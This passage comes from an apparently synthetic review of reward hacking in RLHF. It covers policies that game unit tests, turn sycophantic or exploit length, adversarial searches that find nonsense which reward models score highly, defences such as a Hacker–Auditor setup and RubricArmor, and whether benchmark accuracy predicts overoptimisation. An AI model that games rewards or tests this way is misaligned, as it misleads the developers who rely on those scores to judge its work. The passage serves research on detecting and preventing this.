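| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses produced most of the reduction in sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by almost 9 points. The gate reduced sycophancy further with hardly any loss of helpfulness. Its additional reduction was larger for code gaming, where it cut the rate by another 14 points.

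Exploits also spread between tasks. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A tester who finds a policy gaming unit tests should therefore check it for sycophancy as well. The Auditor's protection transferred less evenly:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
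|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length worked well on both. Transfer between code gaming and the other tasks was much weaker, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. The AUC is the probability that an Auditor rates a random good response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. In the main experiments with Llama 2, which had the same sycophancy and code-gaming rates before training, a KL penalty alone cut code gaming to 47.9%. Auditors trained on other tasks did no better.

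The Auditor may also be learning the simpler task of recognising where a response came from, rather than detecting exploitation, because its good examples come from a dataset and its bad ones from the Hacker. The policy results count against this explanation, because the gate preserved helpfulness in text from a policy that had supplied neither set of examples. The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. The paper's error rates of 4% to 9% on high-scoring responses imply an AUC of at least 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the task, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.79 to 0.84, presumably for different test responses.

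Beigi and colleagues expect the frozen Auditor to withstand ordinary training because it was trained against a Hacker that was trained to evade it, but they did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor. They acknowledge that the method can miss flaws in the preference data and exploits that follow the same internal direction as real improvements.

### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

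A developer can also change the training loss without looking for failures at all. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add one term to the usual loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × m²,

where m is the average score of all the responses in a training batch. They argue that ordinary training lets the size of the reward model's hidden state vary too much, which produces extreme scores on unfamiliar text, and that the new term restrains these scores.

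The penalty doesn't directly restrain extreme scores. A batch with scores of 9, −9, 1 and −1 has an average of zero and therefore no penalty. Differentiating m², the square of the batch's average score, gives every response in the batch the same push, whereas the paper's derivation makes the push towards zero proportional to each score's size. The penalty fixes the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. But Hong and colleagues found that hidden-state sizes varied less after training with it, so it may help for a reason their derivation doesn't capture.

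They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold judge and tested rankings on new prompts with responses from new language models. For a Qwen reward model with 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation with gold rose from 0.587 to 0.611, which means that the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 79% to 81%. Results on RM-Bench, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Skywork data, show a trade-off:

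| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 88.4 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 87.4 | 74.3 | 47.9 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 52.1 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 81.9 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 5% is in the hard setting. Lower accuracy in the easy setting offset most of that gain, and the average hardly changed. The reward model relied less on elaborate style but did not get better at judging content, since accuracy also fell slightly when both responses had the same style.

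In policy training with the smaller Qwen reward models, the gold reward levelled off halfway through with ordinary training but kept rising with the new term. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the new term made the policy's AlpacaEval answers 39% shorter. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. The paper reports this as a 7% increase, but the difference is too small to be reliable with 805 prompts. The method therefore seems to be an easy way to shorten answers without losing quality.

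There is less evidence that it works elsewhere. *BaseReward* (2025) tried a similar penalty on a reward model for text and images, but left it out of the recommended training setup. Hong and colleagues did not attack their reward models, so it is unknown whether their penalty would lower the very high scores that TOMPA found for nonsense.

### RubricArmor: repairing written criteria

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction that pass. A rubric can miss an error that nobody anticipated. If a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only for Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

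Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for these gaps before training starts. In each round of their method, RubricArmor:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. The verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which can't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is present and serious.
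4. A repair model revises the rubric.
5. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

In the next round, the attacker targets the revised rubric and can see its earlier attempts and the resulting repairs. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics ranked the better response higher on nine test sets from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% for the initial rubrics to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

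Writing out the bad answers was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws or a quality check. However, the repair model also had to put any facts needed for grading in the rubric, so some of the gain may come from working out the correct answer more carefully rather than from closing loopholes.

The researchers then trained three Qwen policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from WildChat. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the initial rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. The researchers consider this only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since better rubrics can improve a policy even if it never exploited the old ones.

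Every role except the verifier used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by default. If that model can't detect that a claim is false, the attacker is unlikely to use the claim as a deliberate error, and the quality judge may accept it. The method also must be rerun for each new prompt, whereas a repaired reward model applies to all prompts. *EvoRubrics* (2026) instead updates the rubric-writing model at every step of policy training, so the criteria can adapt to what the policy has learned.

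### Choosing a repair

The table also includes three repairs from earlier sections: Adv-RM, the combined adversarial training against text edits, and HARVE, which edits the scoring vector. The last column shows whether researchers attacked the repaired model again with a method that could adapt to the repair.

| Repair | New human labels | Other models needed | Access to the reward model | Main cost | Adaptive attack on the repaired version |
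|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | None | Two policies, one trained on swapped labels | Scores and full retraining | Five scores per generated token, plus retraining | No |
| RRM | None | None | Full retraining | Several times as much training data | No |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | None for the Hacker's responses | Hacker and small classifier | Internal state, also during policy training | About 72 hours on eight A40 processors | Only while the Auditor was still learning |
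| Sum-to-zero term | None | None | Full retraining | Almost nothing beyond normal training | No |
| RubricArmor | None | Language models for five roles and the verifier | No reward model involved | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt | Yes, by the same attacker |
| Adv-RM | None | Attacker and second reward model | Scores and full retraining | About three times normal training | Yes |
| Combined adversarial training | None | None | Weights, gradients and full retraining | Extra computation at each training step | Yes |
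| HARVE | About 20 labelled pairs per flaw | None | Internal state and last layer | Very little | No |

For a developer who has the original preference data and can do one more training run, RRM has the strongest evidence among the less resource-intensive methods, because its advantage grew as best-of-n sampling became more demanding. RRM changes the data and the sum-to-zero term changes the loss, so they are easy to combine, although none of these experiments did so. If the developer can't retrain the model, HARVE needs the fewest resources to correct a known flaw. The Auditor covers more kinds of exploit but takes far more resources to build.

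A "no" in the last column means that the failures may only have moved. REFORM might remove the misspelt answers that its search found first and leave others that the same search would find next. A developer can check this without a trained attacker by running REFORM's guided search again on the repaired model, or the beam search from Tamber and colleagues with its full budget, and comparing the success rates before and after the repair. A person should also read a sample of the successful attacks, because language models judged the trained policies in all five of the main experiments described here.

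## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results under optimisation

Developers compare reward models on a benchmark because they hope that the one with the higher score will produce the better policy. Whether it does depends partly on what they mean by better. Researchers have measured three outcomes:

- Peak quality is the true quality of the best policy that training reaches, at whatever step.
- Quality at a fixed budget is the true quality after a set number of training steps, or of the responses that best-of-n sampling picks for a set n.
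- The onset of exploitation is the point at which overoptimisation begins, together with how far true quality then falls.

These outcomes can rank the same two reward models differently. In this made-up example, a developer trains one policy against reward model X and another against Y, and measures their true quality along the way:

| Training steps | Trained against X | Trained against Y |
|---|---|---|
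| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 56 | 60 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |
| 300 | 60 | 35 |

Both policies peak at 60, but reward model Y looks better after 100 steps and much worse after 300. Only the whole curve shows that the policy has begun to exploit Y. The ranking depends on the outcome measured, so a single benchmark score can't match every ranking, and a high correlation with one outcome is weak evidence about the others.

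### Ten reward models trained on flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, mainly measured quality at a fixed budget. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who tested human raters.) They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each reward model then served as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs.

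For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and calculated

share of possible gain = (gold reward of the proxy's policy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward of the gold model's policy − gold reward at the start).

If optimising against the gold model raises the starting policy's gold reward from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimising against the proxy raises it from 1.0 to 2.5, the proxy gives 75% of the possible gain.

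The researchers then checked whether accuracy on RewardBench's pairs predicted this share. They measured accuracy as agreement with the gold model. This is more favourable than real conditions, where a benchmark's labels also differ from the judgements that matter to the developer. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They also reported Kendall's tau, which implies that accuracy ordered about 83% of pairs of policies correctly for best-of-n and 73% for PPO.

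Picking the proxy that would produce the best policy was harder. Suppose a developer chooses the most accurate of the nine proxies and scores 1 if its policy is the best, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice. Always picking the second-best policy would score 0.5.

Wen and colleagues also tried to design a better test set. Sampling five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly:

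| Test data | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Two sampled responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Five sampled responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Five responses, best alternative to accuracy | 0.677 | 0.688 |

The gain is no larger than the variation between repeated samples of two responses, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05. The original pairs still predicted best-of-n results better than five sampled responses did, so which responses a test contains can matter more than how many. Extra responses also require more labelling. When the number of human comparisons was fixed, more responses per prompt still improved prediction for best-of-n but made no clear difference for PPO.

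Benchmark accuracy was most predictive of best-of-n results when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, but most predictive of PPO results when it compared excellent responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy's responses end up near the top of the quality range and the reward model has to rank those correctly. A benchmark that mostly compares good answers with obviously bad ones therefore tests the wrong part of the range for PPO.

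Matching the benchmark category to the task did not always help. Accuracy on mathematics was the best predictor of mathematics results for best-of-n, with a correlation of 0.61, but the worst for PPO, at 0.15. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO's mathematics results better (0.31). The researchers suspect that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO training.

A more basic limitation is that random label flips are not the same as a systematic bias. If people prefer response A with probability p, flipping a share α of the labels changes the apparent probability to

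p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α.

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, this is 0.68. The labels are noisier but still favour A, so with enough data the reward model would learn to rank A first. A bias toward length, by contrast, changes which response wins and gives a policy an easy way to raise its score. The difference isn't absolute, since heavy label flipping also made reward models rely more on length in Wu's experiments. Still, the ten reward models shared a base model and differed mostly in the amount of noise, which accuracy measures well. The correlations would probably be lower for ten reward models from different developers, each with a different bias.

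The study also has some evidence on exploitation. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, gold reward hardly fell, however many responses best-of-n chose from. When the model trained with 15% of labels flipped served as gold, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies, even though proxies in the two settings had similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy and overoptimisation should be related if the proxy's errors were purely random, and some of the proxy-gold pairings were far from the resulting curve.

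### Human votes on nine trained policies

The gold judge in that experiment was always another reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used people instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, where a program can check the answers. Each of these prompts comes with 32 responses sampled from one language model, so the errors are ones the model made naturally.

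To find out which scores predict real results, the researchers took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they used its highest-ranked response to each prompt as the chosen response and drew the rejected one at random from its ranking. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs, and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users who didn't know which model had written which answer cast 12,190 votes on these nine models and three others without this DPO training.

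The table shows the resulting ratings, along with each reward model's accuracy on the part of PPE with checkable answers, where guessing gives 50%.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Rating of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | | 1178 |
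| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual chess-style scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement that users could detect.

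RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench than ArmoRM, but ArmoRM's policy got the higher rating. This doesn't show that a lower RewardBench score is a good sign, because all nine reward models scored high. The differences between them were small and may have come partly from tuning to the benchmark.

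Accuracy on PPE's own human votes was the best predictor, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. With only nine reward models, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, and the best of so many is likely to look better than it is. The predictor and the outcome also both come from votes by Chatbot Arena users.

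The accuracies in the table have a correlation of about 0.60 with the ratings, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which shows how heavily such correlations can depend on one model. A team that included Frick had earlier developed the Athene reward models, but the voting was blind, so it is hard to see how this could have affected the ratings.

The experiment measured quality at a fixed budget and used a mild form of optimisation. In this kind of DPO training, the reward model scores a fixed set of responses from the starting policy. It never scores what the policy writes later, so higher scores can't lead the policy to text outside the reward model's training data. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may be more prone to overoptimisation and may need different qualities in a reward model.

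PPE tests directly for exploitation. It plots the share of correct answers among those the reward model selects as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number grew. Measures based on these curves predicted the DPO results less well than simple accuracy did, but the paper suggests they may be more helpful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

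### RewardBench 2 with best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, ran the largest test of how well a benchmark predicts results. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven test sets, covering mathematics, programming, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on these tests. Factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's domains.

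This is strong evidence about quality at a small, fixed budget. Best-of-16 sampling stays close to the starting policy, and the task is very similar to the benchmark. The responses also came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that choosing between them revealed little about the reward model. A developer who samples from a strong policy can therefore expect the benchmark score to make less difference to the results.

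The researchers also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model each time. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs, and the runs took about 13,000 GPU-hours in total. They tried several settings and reported the average score on nine tests for the best checkpoint from any stage of training. The starting model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO, best checkpoint |
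|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or a mixture | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

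The benchmark scores of the reward models in the first row span nearly 19 points, with no visible difference in the resulting policies. The lowest-scoring reward model in that group, at 49.8, produced a better policy than the highest-scoring one. The preference data or the size of the policy, rather than the reward model, may have limited these policies, because their results are close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model that the Allen Institute had trained with DPO on the same data.

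The last row is more surprising because the reward models built on Llama Instruct scored best on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but their policies barely improved on the starting point. The cleanest comparison is between three reward models trained on the Tulu data with the same learning rate and for the same time. Two were built on Tulu, scored about 60 on RewardBench 2 and produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. The third was built on Llama Instruct and scored 69.5, but its policy reached only 56.4. Reducing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

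Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy, and advise developers to copy a leading model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. They don't identify why lineage matters. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained base model and differ only in their post-training, so even this small difference in lineage seems to matter. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data shared the policy's lineage but had learned from different prompts than the policy, and they also lost a few points.

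It is unclear how far the rule extends. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was built on the same Llama model as the policy, but training with it did not improve the policy. That experiment used DPO, and the Skywork reward model had been trained on different prompts, so the result doesn't directly contradict the rule.

Other benchmarks did not reveal these failures either. The reward models built on Llama Instruct scored as well as or better than the plateau group on RM-Bench, RewardBench and both parts of PPE. On PPE's human votes, their accuracy was 63.2% to 63.5%, compared with 59.5% to 63.5% for the plateau group. This measure had predicted DPO results in 2024, but it would have been a poor guide to these PPO runs.

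Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, so all 17 results measure peak quality. This suits a developer who evaluates the policy often and stops at the right time, but it doesn't show any later decline. In the made-up example at the start of this section, X and Y would both score 60. The nine reward models on the plateau may have differed greatly in how long their policies stayed at peak quality.

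### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares exploitation in two training runs that used the generative reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The models' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, split into pairs and excluding the Ties subset, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%.

The researchers then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer from another model, and the policy got +1 if its response won and −1 if it lost. Responses much longer than the reference also got −1, to prevent the policy from winning on length. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on a range of tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and collapsed with RRM-32B.

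To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the reward models gave. Suppose a user says a presentation went badly, and one of two replies is kinder. A reward model that prefers the kinder reply because it has bullet points makes the right choice for a bad reason. A policy trained against it will learn to write bullet points.

The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, then judge whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. Among the correct verdicts, the share with the wrong reasons was much higher for RRM-32B on all three benchmarks:

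| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human votes | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They trained four more reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Two learned only to give the right verdict, and the other two, trained with their R-Align method, earned a reward only if the explanation was also right. The table shows results on HelpSteer3 for all seven reward models. The starting policy averaged 53.9.

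| Reward model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right reason | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | Collapsed |

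Across these reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of all pairs where the model gave both the right verdict and the right reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. This second measure combines accuracy with explanation quality, so the figures don't show how well the share of wrong reasons alone would predict results.

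Much of the contrast between the two measures comes from the collapsed run. For the other six reward models, the published figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin. A developer would want such a measure to predict a collapse, but one collapse is not enough to establish that it can.

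Model lineage could also explain part of the collapse, if it matters for generative reward models as it did in the RewardBench 2 experiments. RRM-32B was the only one of the seven reward models not built on a Qwen3 model, and the policy was Qwen3-8B. On HelpSteer3, the stricter measure also wrongly predicted the effect of training on verdicts for both sizes of Qwen3. Training on verdicts lowered Qwen3-14B's share of right verdicts with right reasons from 44.5% to 40.1%, but its policy did slightly better. It raised Qwen3-8B's share from 39.5% to 40.4%, but its policy did slightly worse.

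The measure also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the others against them. Gemini's own explanations had the lowest error rate of any model tested, 1.6% on PPE's human votes, which may partly reflect agreement with itself. The researchers compared its judgements with human ones on 53 examples and found good agreement. The measure requires a written explanation, so it can't be used on a scalar reward model.

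### Two weaker pieces of evidence

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. In each of its 2,830 pairs, one answer addresses the user's personal criteria and the other avoids them. Human annotators rated the two answers as fairly similar in general quality. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 72% to 76% of the pairs right, depending on the subject.

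The researchers then used six scalar reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a half-billion-parameter policy, and had a language model score the results by the users' criteria. The benchmark's rank correlations with these results were only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, though the researchers describe it as strongly correlated. Older personalised benchmarks had even lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14.

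With six reward models, a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but these intervals reflect the number of test pairs and don't account for the small number of reward models. The result is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

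An older experiment shows that exploitation can start earlier or later while the accuracy of the underlying reward models stays the same. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the researchers trained groups of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Each model was 60% to 75% accurate on held-out comparisons. The researchers trained each one on all of the training data, because less data leads to higher validation loss (the loss on held-out comparisons) and poorer performance. Validation loss is therefore a rough guide to which reward models are undertrained.

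Benchmark accuracy is less useful for predicting when exploitation starts. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped, averaging the scores of five reward models still led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. Using the lowest of the same five scores prevented it. In PPO, the lowest score combined with a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent a decline, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also made the policy considerably worse. The five models' validation losses would have been the same however their scores were combined, so they could not have predicted which method would fail.

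### Why the correlations disagree

The table puts the main results side by side. The correlations are of different types, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | Best-of-n | Fixed budget | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | PPO | Fixed budget | 0.61 |
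| Frick and colleagues | 9 leading models | DPO | Fixed budget | 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Fixed budget | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Peak quality | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 generative models | PPO | One average score per policy | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 and PPO | Fixed budget | 0.26 and 0.37 |

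The correlation of 0.72 across the 17 PPO runs, calculated from the published scores, is very misleading. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, it is −0.72. One reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and ruined its policy, accounts for most of the positive correlation. The negative correlation comes mostly from the reward models built on Llama Instruct, which had the highest benchmark scores but did badly in PPO. Among the nine reward models on the plateau, there is almost no relationship between benchmark score and PPO results.

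The choice of reward models can therefore decide whether a study finds that benchmark accuracy predicts results under optimisation. If the study includes very poor reward models as well as good ones, almost any sensible benchmark will predict the outcome, because telling the two groups apart is easy. If all the reward models are among the leaders, as in the Chatbot Arena experiment, the benchmark has to separate models that differ by a few points, and lineage, training data and chance can easily matter more than those differences. Developers usually face the second situation, because they don't seriously consider reward models with scores as low as 6.1.

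The amount of optimisation also matters. In best-of-16 sampling and DPO on a fixed set of responses, the reward model scores only text that the starting policy would write, which resembles benchmark text. PPO can move the policy far from such text. This would explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n better than PPO in the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues. The results in *Personalized RewardBench* show the opposite, but with six reward models the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

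A benchmark score is a good basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-n with a small n. For PPO, it is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward model that scored 41.4 was clearly worse than the one that scored 49.8, but scores above 49.8 brought no further benefit. This threshold comes from one policy and one set of tests, so it may be different elsewhere. Above the threshold, checking whether the reward model has the same lineage and training prompts as the policy makes more sense than looking for another two points on the leaderboard.

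None of these experiments shows that benchmark accuracy predicts when exploitation begins, and several results suggest it does not. RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy as Qwen3-14B, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Retraining a reward model with Adv-RM barely raised its RewardBench average, but policies trained with the new model stayed better than their starting point for much longer. The top reward model in the revised RewardBench 2 table also gave high scores to TOMPA's nonsense text, although finding that text required a trained attacker.

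## Why accuracy falls short, and how to measure exploitation directly

Suppose again that a reward model badly overrates one response in 1,000. These responses are worthless but get its top score, and it ranks all other responses correctly. About 0.2% of random pairs contain a worthless response, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%. On 3,000 random pairs it would make about six mistakes, which a developer might well attribute to bad labels. But best-of-16 sampling returns a worthless response on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on 63%.

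Another reward model could also rank 99.8% of pairs correctly but make mistakes only between responses of almost equal quality. Best-of-n sampling with that model would lose almost no quality at any n. Accuracy can't distinguish the two models because it weights every mistake equally and counts mistakes at the rate they occur before any optimisation.

### When accuracy is enough

Under one set of assumptions, accuracy does determine the results of best-of-n sampling. Wen and colleagues, who trained the ten reward models on flipped labels, start from the case that Gao and colleagues considered, a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, and take both to be normally distributed. Write G for the variance of the gold reward and Z for the variance of the noise, and measure both rewards from their averages. A response with proxy reward r then has an average gold reward of d × r, where

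d = G / (G + Z).

Now take two random responses. The difference in their gold rewards and the difference in their proxy rewards are both normal, with a correlation of √d. The reward model ranks the pair correctly if the two differences have the same sign. Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

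The same assumptions give the gain from best-of-n. Choosing the highest of n proxy scores raises the proxy reward by a number of standard deviations that depends only on n. Multiplying this increase by d gives the gain in gold reward, which is √d times the gain from selecting by gold reward itself.

| Accuracy | Share of each proxy gain that is real (d) | Share of the possible gold gain (√d) |
|---|---|---|
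| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The last column holds for every n, so under the formula a more accurate reward model is always better. For a reward model with 99.8% accuracy, the formula predicts more than 99.99% of the possible gain. The reward model in the opening example has that accuracy and still returns a worthless response on most prompts at n = 1,000. The formula fails there because the errors depend on response quality, with zero error on nearly every response and enormous errors on the worst ones.

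Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy.

A low error rate gives a developer some protection under best-of-n sampling, because selecting from n draws makes any response at most n times as likely as before. If one response in 1,000 is worthless, at most 1.6% of best-of-16 outputs can be worthless. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a far weaker limit because the ideal policy's probabilities grow exponentially with reward, so even a tiny error rate guarantees very little.

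### Errors with heavy tails

Normal noise makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when they are more common. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

exp(ct) × P(error > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every c > 0.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy could leave nearly all its behaviour unchanged but produce errors above 1,000 in 0.5% of responses, instead of one in a million. This adds at least 5 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. Producing errors above 1,000,000 in 0.0005% of responses also adds at least 5, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while the average quality of its responses stays the same.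 Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the same trick requires more KL divergence as the errors it uses get larger. Adding 5 to the average reward takes 26 nats through errors above 10 and 250 nats through errors above 100. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit.

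The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence and the reward would more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to improve. They also looked for heavy tails in Starling 7B, an older reward model, and found that its scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. TOMPA later used a stronger search and found far higher scores for nonsense on newer reward models.

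Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a reward model safe. The errors in the opening example have an upper limit, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, but best-of-1,000 still fails because the errors are linked to quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality either.

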